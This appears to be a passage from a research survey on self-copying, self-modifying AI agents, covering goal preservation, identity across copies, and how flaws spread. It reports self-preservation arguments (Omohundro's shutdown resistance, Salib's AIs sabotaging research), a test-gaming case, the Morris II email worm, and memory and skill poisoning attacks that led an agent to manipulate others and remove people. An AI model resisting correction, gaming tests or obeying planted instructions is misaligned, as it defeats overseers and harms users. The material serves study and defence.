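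A shared memory avoids this but can fail for all the copies at once. Suppose five copies each have their own memory store, and each store is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least one copy is without its memory about 4.9% of the time, but all five are without theirs only one ten-billionth of the time. If they share one such store, all five are without their memory 1% of the time. The shared store has fewer interruptions, but each one stops the whole group. A false entry in the shared store is also immediately available to every copy.

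Copies can also keep separate memories and exchange messages, as Dalek's three machines did. They got one another's addresses from a central hub, and each kept its own connections. An early message got lost, but the next routine check repaired the connection. Exchanging messages limits how far the machines drift apart without making them depend on a single memory store, although each learns only what the others send.

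Money creates a more direct conflict. An agent that costs $24 a day to run, has $100, and needs three days to finish a job would finish alone with $28 left. If it starts a copy and both attempt the whole job, the money runs out after about two days and neither finishes. If they can divide the work perfectly, they finish in a day and a half for the same $72. The copy costs nothing extra only if the work divides well, and the agent would need to know this before starting the copy.

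The repeated-termination tests show how copying can displace the task it is meant to serve. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most surplus instances, 90 across its trials, but created a separate deployment in only 20% of those trials. Liu and colleagues call this combination of aggressive copying and poor results especially dangerous. On a rented cluster, the surplus instances would also have cost money.

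### Would an agent trust its changed self?

Copying and repair can both preserve an agent's present goals, whereas self-modification can change them. The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives an early, informal version of the argument that capable agents would protect their goals. Omohundro argues that an agent that takes whatever actions best serve its goal has a strong reason to improve its own software, because it will then perform better for the rest of its existence. But a change that alters its goal will also last, and may lead it to act badly by its present standards. His example is an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

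Omohundro concludes that these agents will study themselves closely before making changes, state their goals explicitly and protect them. They will also resist being turned off, because being off prevents them from pursuing their goals, as when a chess robot can't play chess. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent with these drives would deliberately undo a human correction to its goals, not just because its backup was out of date.

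Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the stored goal itself, so that the agent satisfies it by changing the record. Storing the goal might take so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to use. Or an agent might gain by visibly adopting a new goal, such as a commitment to retaliate no matter the consequences, because this would deter attackers. He considers the first two unlikely in practice.

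One objection is that a language-model agent has no explicit goal to protect, only trained dispositions and some editable text. Omohundro's answer is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel between them and never be better off. So he expects a self-improving agent to look for such inconsistencies in itself and remove them. This argument is better suited to a future agent that plans its own redesign than to one that adds notes to a memory file.

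Although agents have reason to be careful, Omohundro expects them to improve themselves and to work around barriers people put in their way. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. People worry that they can't ensure a more capable AI will share their goals. Salib argues that an AI has the same problem with any more capable system it creates, including a new version of itself. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand, and his argument requires only that the AI acts as if it had goals and reasons.

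An AI and its successor may conflict even if they have the same goal. If an AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, a successor with that goal, even an exact copy, will want to maximise its own production, and the two will compete for metal. Salib thinks self-referring goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself and not for what happens in the world at large. If he is right, copying an agent doesn't always preserve its goal in the sense the agent would care about.

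Even if the two systems instead share a single scoring rule that counts every paper clip, the successor may learn a different goal from it. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value the keys themselves as well as opening chests. Similarly, an AI that had learned to value bending metal might produce a successor that valued casting it, even though training had rewarded both systems for making paper clips. To prevent this, the AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters, which people can't yet do reliably for any large model.

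Some readers objected that an AI wouldn't compete with a modified version of itself, because the two would be the same system. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, replied that identity doesn't matter here, because an AI whose goals have been changed will try to keep the new ones and won't change back. He accepts that an AI might stop improving itself just before its goals shifted, but doubts that it could identify that moment unless it could read and monitor its own parameters.

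Omohundro and Salib agree that changed goals are a danger to the agent, so much of their disagreement comes down to the size of the risk. Suppose an upgrade makes an agent *g* times as effective but has a probability *p* of replacing its goal, in which case it achieves nothing by its old standards. The upgrade improves the expected result if:

g × (1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/g

An agent that could double its effectiveness should accept any risk of its goals changing below 50%, and one that could become ten times as effective should accept any risk below 90%. If the changed agent would do as much harm by the old standards as it would otherwise have done good, these limits fall to 25% and 45%. For large improvements, showing that a successor might have different goals isn't enough to support Salib's conclusion. The risk also has to be very high, or the agent has to be risk-averse.

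Salib's argument is stronger if the agent can wait, because an agent that expects to learn how to upgrade safely has little reason to accept even a 10% risk today. He predicts that AIs will wait. He distinguishes three abilities, which could emerge in six different orders: improving oneself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved system with one's own goals. An AI that recognises the risk before it learns alignment will hold back until it can align its successor, while one that learns alignment first never has a reason to pause.

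Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs made the decisions. Models have improved quickly since 2024, but this doesn't test his prediction, because developers made the decisions.

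But waiting is risky for an AI because, as Salib's own paper points out, developers tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. He treats this as an extra reason for AIs to obstruct human research, possibly by corrupting data or adding faults to code. It is just as much a reason for an AI to improve itself before its developers replace it. And if AIs did sabotage research to protect themselves, their reluctance to self-improve would offer little reassurance.

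Some improvements also carry little risk to an agent's goals. Salib concedes that running on faster hardware is relatively safe, though he thinks a large increase in speed could still change an AI's priorities. A better search tool or a more efficient memory index leaves the model unchanged. Agents can gain a great deal from such changes, as the agents in *Hyperagents* did without any change to their weights. Salib's argument therefore applies much more to retraining and building new models than to the edits agents commonly make now.

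Selection weakens the argument further. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online essay, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, but that people may not like the result. Even if most AIs chose not to improve themselves, those that did would pull ahead. Salib replies that AIs might coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code, and that this would be easiest at first, when there are few of them. His reply assumes that AIs could understand one another's code, which he admits may be hard, and that they would decide which versions survive, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine an outside process did.

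There is little direct evidence on whether current agents protect their goals. Liu and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, after giving them identity files with low, medium or high levels of security awareness. Agents with the high-security file mostly left it unchanged, while some of the others rewrote theirs. The high-security agents may have been preserving their goals, but a file that stresses caution and verification could also make an agent wary of any edit.

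The rewritten files didn't make the agents less safe. Liu and colleagues gave four models the medium-security file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten, then tested them with 30 attempts to plant malicious instructions. The share of successful attacks fell for all four, from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B but by only one case for two of the others. Much of the popular material on the forum concerned security, which may have made the agents more cautious, and a forum full of bad advice could have made them less safe.

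The five capabilities, taken in pairs, support one another in some conditions and interfere in others. The last column of the table gives an overall judgement based on the cases above and in earlier sections.

| Pair | How they reinforce each other | How they conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and copying | A running copy can wake or rebuild a stopped one | A mistaken check can turn one repair into many surplus copies | Reinforce |
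| Repair and self-modification | An agent can write a new part to replace a lost one | Repair can erase authorised changes or restore harmful ones | Conflict |
| Repair and memory | Stored records show what to rebuild | A full restore erases useful notes; a partial one may keep the fault | Conflict |
| Repair and resources | Money pays for backups and restarts | Recovery uses money meant for the task | Reinforce, unless money is short |
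| Copying and memory | A copy can start with the original's experience | Separate memories diverge; a shared one fails for every copy | Conflict |
| Copying and resources | Copies can earn money or divide the work | Each copy adds costs and may compete for the same customers | Depends on the task |
| Copying and self-modification | Copies can inherit an improvement, and an unchanged copy is a fallback | A changed copy may pursue a different goal | Conflict if goals change |
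| Memory and self-modification | Notes show which changes worked | Old memories can outweigh a new identity file | Both, often at once |
| Memory and resources | Records of orders and customers prevent waste | Longer records cost more to store and process | Reinforce |
| Resources and self-modification | Better tools can raise income, which pays for more changes | Failed changes cost money | Reinforce, if the changes work |

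## When a copied or changed agent is still the same agent

When an agent has been copied and changed, its owner has to decide which version, if any, inherits the original's approval, permissions and commitments. Suppose a company uses an agent to buy supplies. The company's safety team has approved the agent, which may spend up to $500 a day and has promised a supplier an answer by Friday. On Monday the company copies the agent to one host in Oslo and another in Lima, then shuts down the original. On Tuesday someone deletes some notes from the Oslo copy's memory and adds others. On Wednesday the company replaces the model behind the Lima copy but doesn't change its files.

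By Wednesday evening, five common criteria of sameness give conflicting answers.

| Criterion | Oslo copy (altered memory) | Lima copy (new model) | Which is still the original agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | No | Oslo only |
| Same instance | No | No | Neither |
| Same persona | Yes, on file | Yes, on file | Both |
| Same memory | No | Yes, on file | Lima only |
| Same recorded lineage | Descends from the original | Descends from the original | Whichever one the company authorised to continue |

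### Weights and instances

Weights are a poor way to identify an agent, though they are easy to compare. Thousands of customers may run agents on the same hosted model, so the company's agent could share its weights with a competitor's. If an agent had to keep its weights to remain the same agent, every model upgrade would turn it into a different one.

The instance criterion is too narrow, because if an instance is one running process, the original agent ended each time its harness restarted. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a broader version in *Where is the Mind?*, which asks which parts of a language model, if any, count as a single mind. Their "virtual instance" is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Hardware is a poor way to tell instances apart because one conversation can move between servers, and one processor can handle many conversations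 at once.

Beckmann and Butlin's case for the virtual instance depends on how a model uses earlier text. For every token, the model stores intermediate results that it uses to predict later ones. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier positions. The links can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", the model had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the line's first word. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would read the words already written but not inherit the plan, and might end with "habit". The same model on a new server would reread the transcript and rebuild almost the same internal state. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a virtual instance can survive a change of server but not a change of model.

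On this view, Wednesday's replacement ends whatever conversation the Lima copy was having. Monday's case is harder to classify because Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a new server continues the old instance or starts another with the same reconstructed past. If Oslo and Lima both rebuild the same conversation, they can't both be the single instance that continues. A virtual instance is also too short-lived to be what a safety approval covers, since one purchasing agent may have hundreds of separate conversations.

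Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas, which are stable sets of dispositions inside the model. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from a helpful assistant to a very different character contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever it runs. The two copies would then share one mind on Monday, and a stranger's agent with the same model and persona would share it too. After Wednesday's change, the Lima copy would no longer share that mind.

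In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the internal state stored from a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They asked the model who it was ten times with the original state and ten times with the edited one. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original state and a language model every time with the edited state. The visible text was the same in both cases, so part of a persona's persistence comes from stored internal state. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects to drawing boundaries from such evidence, because finding a way to control a trait doesn't show where one AI mind ends. Beckmann and Butlin treat the persona views as serious candidates but don't choose between them and the virtual instance.

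### The same persona file

A copied agent can keep its original persona file, but the file affects the agent only when the harness, the software that runs the model, loads it. In February 2026, an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised OpenClaw harness, replied to its user's greeting as if Paul were someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the harness. When a session began, the harness put the persona into the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. When the session resumed, it left the persona out, though the conversation history was intact.

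Fraile Navarro tried to reproduce the fault in 40 sessions, and 37 failed in at least one way, for example by referring to Paul in the third person or not recognising that the user was addressing the agent. None of 20 control sessions failed when the harness reloaded the persona on every turn. Sometimes the history alone was enough to sustain the persona. After a detailed chat with a person, none of 20 agents without the reloaded persona treated Paul as someone else. But when a single automated status check replaced that chat, all ten sessions failed. Reloading the persona fixed the problem in ten out of ten sessions.

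The change could go unnoticed in normal conversation. In a follow-up test, 18 agents seemed to recover after the user corrected them, yet only one identified itself as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 agents in the control group. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring categories after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result, with 0 of the 18 agents and 15 of the 17 controls identifying as Paul.

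The study covers one model and one persona, and it measured what the agents called themselves, not whether they did harm. But the resumed sessions had also lost the instructions for the automated checks and the chat channel, because the harness stored them in the same part of the prompt. A spending limit kept there would have been lost too. An inspector who compared the persona files in Oslo and Lima would miss this fault because the files are identical.

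### Memory and the problem of two successors

According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, two systems are the same "functional self" to the degree that their current memories, beliefs and goals are alike and play the same part in their decisions. A system continues an earlier stage if it treats that stage's experiences and commitments as its own and acts on them.

This definition allows for degrees. Tuesday's edit makes the Oslo copy less similar to the original, but the copy may still be a continuation of it. The Lima copy has every memory, but its new model may not use them. If the original learned to avoid an unreliable supplier, and the Lima copy has that memory but orders from the supplier anyway, the memory no longer guides its purchases. A reviewer would have to watch what the copy buys, because a file comparison wouldn't reveal the change.

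On this account, how an agent got its memories doesn't matter in itself, and even an invented past can belong to a functional self. That may suit the paper's concern with AI welfare, but it is a poor rule for granting permissions. An attacker who gave a new agent the right memories and goals would create the same functional self, even though the company never authorised the new agent to spend money.

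Even without an attacker, memory can't show which of Monday's two copies, if either, is the original agent. That evening both have the same memories, so comparing them in more detail wouldn't help. If those memories make the Oslo copy identical to the original, they make the Lima copy identical to it too. Oslo and Lima would then have to be one agent, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But they can't be one agent, because the company can switch off one while the other goes on buying.

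Philosophers call this the problem of fission. Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which a person could have with more than one successor. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* follows him and suggests that deleting one of two exact copies need not harm the agent's interests, because its projects continue in the other. A company that approved one buyer with one budget can't accept two successors so easily, and to choose between them it needs a fact that isn't part of either copy.

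### A record of which copy continues

In September 2026, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, proposed recording which copy has the authority to continue. They define a persistent agent as three things:

P = (I, M, B)

The agent's identity, I, is a record of its name, relationships and values. Its private memory, M, includes unfinished work. Its "body", B, is its versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness, host and chat accounts are replaceable. When an agent only moves to another set-up, I and B must stay at the same version, and M must extend the earlier memory.

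Zhao and Zhao then separate operations that people often confuse:

| Operation | What happens | Is it still the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | A new process starts in the same set-up | Yes |
| Resume | A session or task reopens | Yes, if it reloads the same identity, memory and body |
| Migrate | A new model, harness, host or chat service replaces the old one | Yes, once the required checks pass |
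| Evolve | The body changes through its version history | Yes, with a new body version |
| Update identity | The identity record changes under its own rules | Yes, with a new identity version |
| Replicate | The same saved state runs in two places | The copies share a lineage, but only one can be the sole continuation |
| Fork | An independently governed agent starts | No, it is a new agent with its own identity and private memory |

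In the example, Monday's copying is replication, and Wednesday's new model is a migration. Tuesday's edit counts as a repair if the company authorised it and as a break in the record if it didn't, even if the same notes were deleted either way.

A valid migration must satisfy six conditions, which Zhao and Zhao call invariants:

1. **Identity and lineage:** the agent keeps its identity version and recorded ancestry.
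2. **Memory:** the new memory extends or properly converts the old one, with no silent reset.
3. **Body:** the same version of the code runs, unless someone separately approves a change.
4. **Authority:** at most one cooperating copy can act as the continuation.
5. **Capability:** any abilities gained or lost in the move are visible.
6. **Self-description:** the name of a model, host or account doesn't replace the agent's own identity.

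Paul's resumed sessions would have failed the sixth condition. The fourth condition deals with fission, and Zhao and Zhao implement it with fencing. Each period of authority has a number, and the software rejects work that carries an old number. To move an agent, the operator first stops the source from taking new work and fences it, then saves its state and checks the saved files. The target connects to its own model and credentials, loads the files and passes further checks before it takes a higher number and resumes the work.

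Suppose the original purchasing agent had number 7, and the company makes the Lima copy the agent's continuation and gives it number 8. The software then rejects a delayed order that arrives from the original with number 7. The company can still run the Oslo copy, but as a fork with its own identity and budget.

Zhao and Zhao tested this design with an agent that had been in use for some time. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched its model and harness from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and changed its chat service from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, body version and 22 past task numbers throughout. In another test, an agent did half of a small data task on one computer and the other half on another.

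They also moved agents from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. After one qualifying run, all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five control runs without a move. In another run, the researchers killed the process while it was waiting for a reply. The task resumed from its saved point and finished only once, and the software rejected a reply with the old attempt's identifier. Every source that had handed over its state would not run afterwards.

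These are good tests of record-keeping, but the tasks were simple arithmetic and a person supervised the Muse runs. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agents behaved the same after a move.

The software would not have prevented Monday's problem either, because the hosts don't share a lock. Each host takes a number higher than both its own last number and a minimum recorded in the imported files. If an operator loaded the same saved state in Oslo and Lima, both hosts could take number 8 without detecting each other. Zhao and Zhao leave it to the people in charge to activate only one.

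The guarantee also excludes a detached copy that has working credentials. Slack doesn't check an agent's authority number, and neither would a supplier's website. If the Oslo copy has the password, the website will accept its orders even when the company's lineage record lists Lima as the only continuation. The record can establish which copy is entitled to act, but to stop the Oslo copy, someone has to cancel the credentials or the service has to check with an outside authority.

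### When an agent can change the tests that identify it

A record can settle which copy continues only if the copies can't rewrite it. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers a system that can modify everything, including the tests by which anyone would recognise it. The argument uses three operations on the system's state. U updates the system, D applies the tests that tell its features apart, and R produces its description of itself. The order of two operations can matter, and the commutator measures the difference:

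[U, D] = UD − DU

If this is zero, updating and then testing gives the same result as testing and then updating, so the update leaves the tests undisturbed. Perrier proves that if the self-description is built from the tests, together with parts that the update leaves alone, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. For example, if the self-description applies the tests twice, so that R = D², then:

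[U, R] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]

Unless these terms cancel out, an update that changes the tests also changes the system's description of itself, and the new description is then not a continuation of the old one.

Suppose the purchasing agent identifies itself as the approved buyer by checking that it refuses orders above $500. If an update raises both its limit and the threshold in the check to $5,000, the agent still passes, and only someone who kept the old check can detect the change. If two copies update themselves differently, each may pass its own version of the check. Perrier concludes that choosing the successor then requires a rule from outside the system.

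It is unclear whether a language model's description of itself has the algebraic form the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't rule out a stable identity, because some features could survive both the update and the change in the tests. But the practical point doesn't depend on the algebra. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that earned a perfect score by removing the markers had disabled a test in much the same way. If the Lima copy could edit the company's lineage record, the record would be no better evidence than the copy's own account.

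### What a model takes itself to be

An agent may act on its own view of what it is, even if that view differs from the company's record. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six things that a model can coherently treat as itself: the current instance, the weights, the collective of all running instances, the lineage of versions in a model family, the character, and the whole system of model, memory, tools and social setting. A model that identifies with its weights has a reason to resist Wednesday's replacement, while one that identifies with its character may see the new model as a way to continue. Douglas and colleagues found that telling a model to identify with a different one of these can change its behavior as much as giving it a different goal.

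One experiment measured how models feel about having their identity switched, as far as ratings can show this. Fifteen models each received a description of their identity and then rated possible replacements from −2 to +2. A description based on the weights averaged 0.59, a reworded version 0.58, and one based on character 0.58. A self-contradictory description averaged −1.72, so the models were responding to the content and not only to the wording.

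In a second experiment, 13 models received one of the six boundaries and then rated the alternatives. Depending on the boundary, they chose the one they already had in 75% to 96% of trials. When the prompt gave only a name and the words "an AI assistant", they preferred to switch 84% of the time. A paragraph of instructions can therefore largely determine whether a model favours a change to its identity. The prompt was not the only influence, since 11 of the 13 models rated character highest when they started with only the name and those words. These are only ratings, however, and a model that gives a replacement a low score may do nothing to prevent it.

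Hao and Ho (2026) used training instead of prompts in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions. The dialogues specified what "I" referred to and when it would end, but included no preferences about survival or copying. They then asked the models to choose between options in invented situations. The table gives averages across the five models.

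| What the model identified with | Change in how often it rejected a proposal to end that thing | Called an identical copy "me" | Accepted shutdown if an identical copy took over | Approved an unnecessary copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | Under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 43% |
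| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 45% |
| Running instance | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 24% |

The models mostly became protective only of what they identified with. Those that identified with their weights resisted losing them but usually accepted shutdown if the same weights would run elsewhere. Their acceptance fell from 74% to 18% when an unrelated model would run instead.

These results imply a trade-off for developers. The four self-conceptions that made models more willing to give way to a copy also made them more willing to create copies. Models that identified with the running instance approved fewer copies but strongly resisted being shut down.

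The same pattern appeared when the models configured a successor. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences set up the successor as a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time. The untrained models did so 4% of the time and nearly always had the successor follow the operator instead.

The models had no tools, so the percentages describe stated choices, not attempts to escape or replicate. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. An agent's opinion also doesn't determine who may act for the company. The Oslo and Lima copies would probably give the same answer if asked on Monday evening which of them was the original.

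### What carries over to the copy

The company can use different answers for different purposes. A safety approval is a judgement about behaviour, so it depends on everything that shapes behaviour, including the weights, the memory and the files the harness loads.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested a change like Wednesday's. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, a rule-following office assistant, and the same three memories of resisting pressure. The models then faced 96 workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields, many of which involved pressure to break a rule, for example from an impatient manager. Repeats and comparison conditions brought the total to 5,760 runs.

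Gemma 4 followed the rules in 97.1% of runs after a final challenge to its decision, compared with 94.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 93.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Replacing Gemma with GLM would therefore roughly double violations, from 29 to 62 in every 1,000 such decisions. Reloading the same model in a new session made no significant difference.

Kang and colleagues conclude that identity survived the switch between GLM and DeepSeek, whose scores differed by 0.7 points. That conclusion is too strong, because the margin of error allows a true difference of up to 3.5 points, which is larger than either of the differences they count as drift. Their evidence for a difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is also weak, because the true difference could be as small as 0.1 points.

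An owner would learn little by asking the new model whether it will follow the rules, since every model in every run expressed a strong commitment to them before making its decisions. The shared persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Adding a note that the agent's identity had stayed the same though its infrastructure had changed also made no significant difference.

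The Lima copy therefore needs a new safety test. So does the Oslo copy, because changes to memory alone can greatly weaken an agent's refusals, as Shao and colleagues found. On Monday, before either copy was changed, the approval of the agent's behaviour could reasonably carry over to an exact copy in the same set-up. But the safety team had approved one agent spending $500 a day, and two copies with the same limit could together spend $1,000 a day.

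Even a perfect copy needs a separate decision about its permissions. Zhao and Zhao's rule is that copying memory doesn't copy authority. They add that if a move takes away an ability, tasks that need it should stop. If the move adds an ability, they say someone should approve its use. If the Lima server can reach the payroll system, the agent shouldn't gain access to payroll just because it now runs there.

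An agent's memory is an unreliable record of obligations such as the promise to the supplier. On Monday both copies remember the promise, so the supplier might get two different answers on Friday. If Tuesday's edit deleted it from the Oslo copy and the company had chosen that copy as the agent's continuation, the supplier might get no answer. The company can avoid both outcomes by recording the promise as an unfinished task and assigning it to one copy. Whether the agent's promise legally binds the company is a separate question.

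In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a penalty deters an AI agent only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved and makes that agent's goals harder to achieve. They imagine a home assistant that, to improve an internet connection, starts 17 copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents. One of the agents authorises an illegal connection, but months later nobody can tell which, and some of the agents no longer exist.

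If the company's Oslo copy places a fraudulent order, cutting the Lima copy's budget won't deter the Oslo copy. Deleting the Oslo copy would stop it, but the threat of deletion may not deter an agent that regards the surviving copy as itself. The models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with a goal accepted replacement by an identical copy 95% of the time. The company could instead cancel the credentials both copies use, but this would also stop the Lima copy, which may have done nothing wrong. Stopping both may still be justified if the fraud came from a fault they both inherited on Monday.

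## How a flaw in one agent reaches its copies

The Oslo and Lima copies could commit the same fraud because they started from the same saved state. This is inheritance, in which a copy starts with its parent's fault. Faults can also spread later by contagion, when agents pick them up from one another through messages, shared memory or shared tools. Through selection, which is slower, changes that help copies last or multiply tend to become more common, even if they harm people. Fixing an agent before copying it keeps its copies from inheriting the fault, but contagion can bring the fault back, and selection favours any copies that the repair missed.

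### Inheritance: what a copy starts with

A copy can inherit a flaw in any part it takes from its parent. The flaw is harder to correct if no one can reach every copy at once.

| Where the flaw is | What happens in the copies | Who can correct all of them at once |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every agent on that model has the flaw, related or not | The provider, if it hosts the model; nobody, if the copies run downloaded weights |
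| Identity files | The harness loads the faulty instruction at every start | Nobody, unless all the copies load one central file |
| Memory | The flaw may stay hidden until a task calls up the entry | Nobody, unless the copies share one memory store |
| Leaked credentials | Whoever has the key can use the same accounts as the copies | The service that issued the key |

Leaked credentials are unusual because the owner can have them cancelled without finding the copies. A false memory has no such switch.

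The closest measurement of inheritance comes from SkillMisevo-Bench, an experiment covered in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey of 683 papers. The researchers gave agents a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks and let them write reusable skills based on what they had done. They then exported the skill files and rebuilt a clean session from them, much as a copy made from files would start. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, later retrieved those skills in 19, and still did harm in the clean session in 15.

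The other six combinations may still have been unsafe, because an unsafe skill does nothing until a task calls for it. A new copy can therefore pass its tests and still carry the flaw.

In a smaller test with two combinations, attacks in the clean session succeeded 16.0% of the time when the agent had done no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. About three quarters of the increase came from the first three tasks.

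Cleaning an agent before copying it makes the copy safer but also removes useful skills. The same researchers built a system that narrows unsafe skills and retires those with bad results. It cut successful attacks in the clean session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on ordinary tasks in that session also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

Copies are also poor judges of one another because they inherit the same flaws. In *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 laboratory study, a researcher emailed two agents called Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the chat account that the researcher had said was stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as further confirmation. Doug and Mira weren't copies, but they ran on the same model and relied on the same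 account. If a company had its Lima copy check its Oslo copy's work, both could approve it because of the same mistake.

### Contagion through messages

Harmful text can spread from one agent to another without either agent being copied. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm made of text, which they called Morris II after the worm of 1988. They built email assistants that stored incoming mail and consulted old messages when drafting replies. A specially written email caused an assistant to repeat the harmful text in its reply, along with private information from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could pass the text on in the same way, without anyone clicking on a link. Because the researchers had built the assistants themselves, the experiment showed that a worm can spread this way, but not how far it would spread through real email.

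Two years later, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had lasting memory, email accounts and a shared chat server, and harmful rules spread between them less noticeably. A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added made-up holidays on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members.

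Ash refused to follow the new rules about half the time. The researcher reworded them after each refusal, and eventually Ash complied in every case. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. This gave the attacker a way to reach a second agent, though receiving a link doesn't make an agent obey it. A link is also harder to review than copied text, because the document can become harmful after someone has checked it.

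In another case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, told Ash that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, but failed because its account there had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, people in the laboratory were asking about the message.

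The agents did resist an attack that looked more like a conventional worm. A researcher asked one agent to broadcast a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm about deleted data. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to pass them on, and it refused again when the researcher put similar instructions in an image. An agent may therefore recognise an obvious attack and still forward a friendly-looking document that does comparable damage.

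These cases are good evidence of the ways harmful rules can spread, but poor evidence of how often they would spread in a carefully managed company. They are individual cases, so they don't establish a rate of infection. Twenty researchers were also trying to make the agents fail, and the laboratory had given the agents unusually broad permissions, against OpenClaw's own security advice.

Useful knowledge spread the same way. Doug taught Mira how to get around a problem downloading papers, and later warned it that a researcher's requests to move files looked like manipulation. Mira replied that it would stop complying, but the researchers found no lasting record of this decision in its memory files, so it may not have affected Mira's later behaviour. The link to the harmful constitution, by contrast, was in Ash's memory file. A fault saved in memory will last longer than a correction made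 only in conversation.

Copies may also be too open with one another. An agent called Flux once read its own chat messages, mistook them for messages from a second instance of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes. An attacker posing as an agent's copy might exploit the same openness.

### Contagion through shared memory and tools

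An agent can also pick up a fault without receiving any message from the infected agent. Suppose an attack causes a sales agent to store a false note in its private memory, and the harness later moves notes that seem useful into a memory the whole team shares. An accounting agent can then read the note without ever having encountered the attack, and a monitor that checks only the messages between the two agents will not detect the transfer.

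*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, an experiment on this route. Without protection, attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 34.7% on another. With checks at each stage, from one agent writing a private memory to another using the shared one, the rates fell to 0.9% and 0.2%. The checks block new infections but don't clean up what agents have already derived from old ones.

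An attacker may be able to corrupt a group of agents by supplying only a small part of what they learn from. In PoisonedEvolution, also covered in the survey, agents turned records of past work into skills, and an attacker had contributed 10% of the records. The harmful behaviour ended up in the resulting skill in 91% of 600 trials with one system and 61.5% of 600 with another. The attacker couldn't edit the skills directly, but the systems added the behaviour because it appeared repeatedly in the records and seemed useful.

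A fault can persist in shared tools after someone has deleted its source. In an experiment called EVOMAL, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a coding agent's library. When the agent wrote a new skill, it sometimes imitated one of these, including the harmful part, and saved the result under a new name where it could find it in later tasks. Across six models, agents did this in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 tasks, adding 31 to 64 malicious skills to the original eight.

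The researchers then removed the eight originals and continued for five rounds, with newly written skills replacing older ones. The problem disappeared at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, and gradually declined with GPT-OSS. With Qwen3 it persisted without the originals, and by the fifth round 68% of tasks produced another malicious skill. The figure for Gemma 4 was 29.4%.

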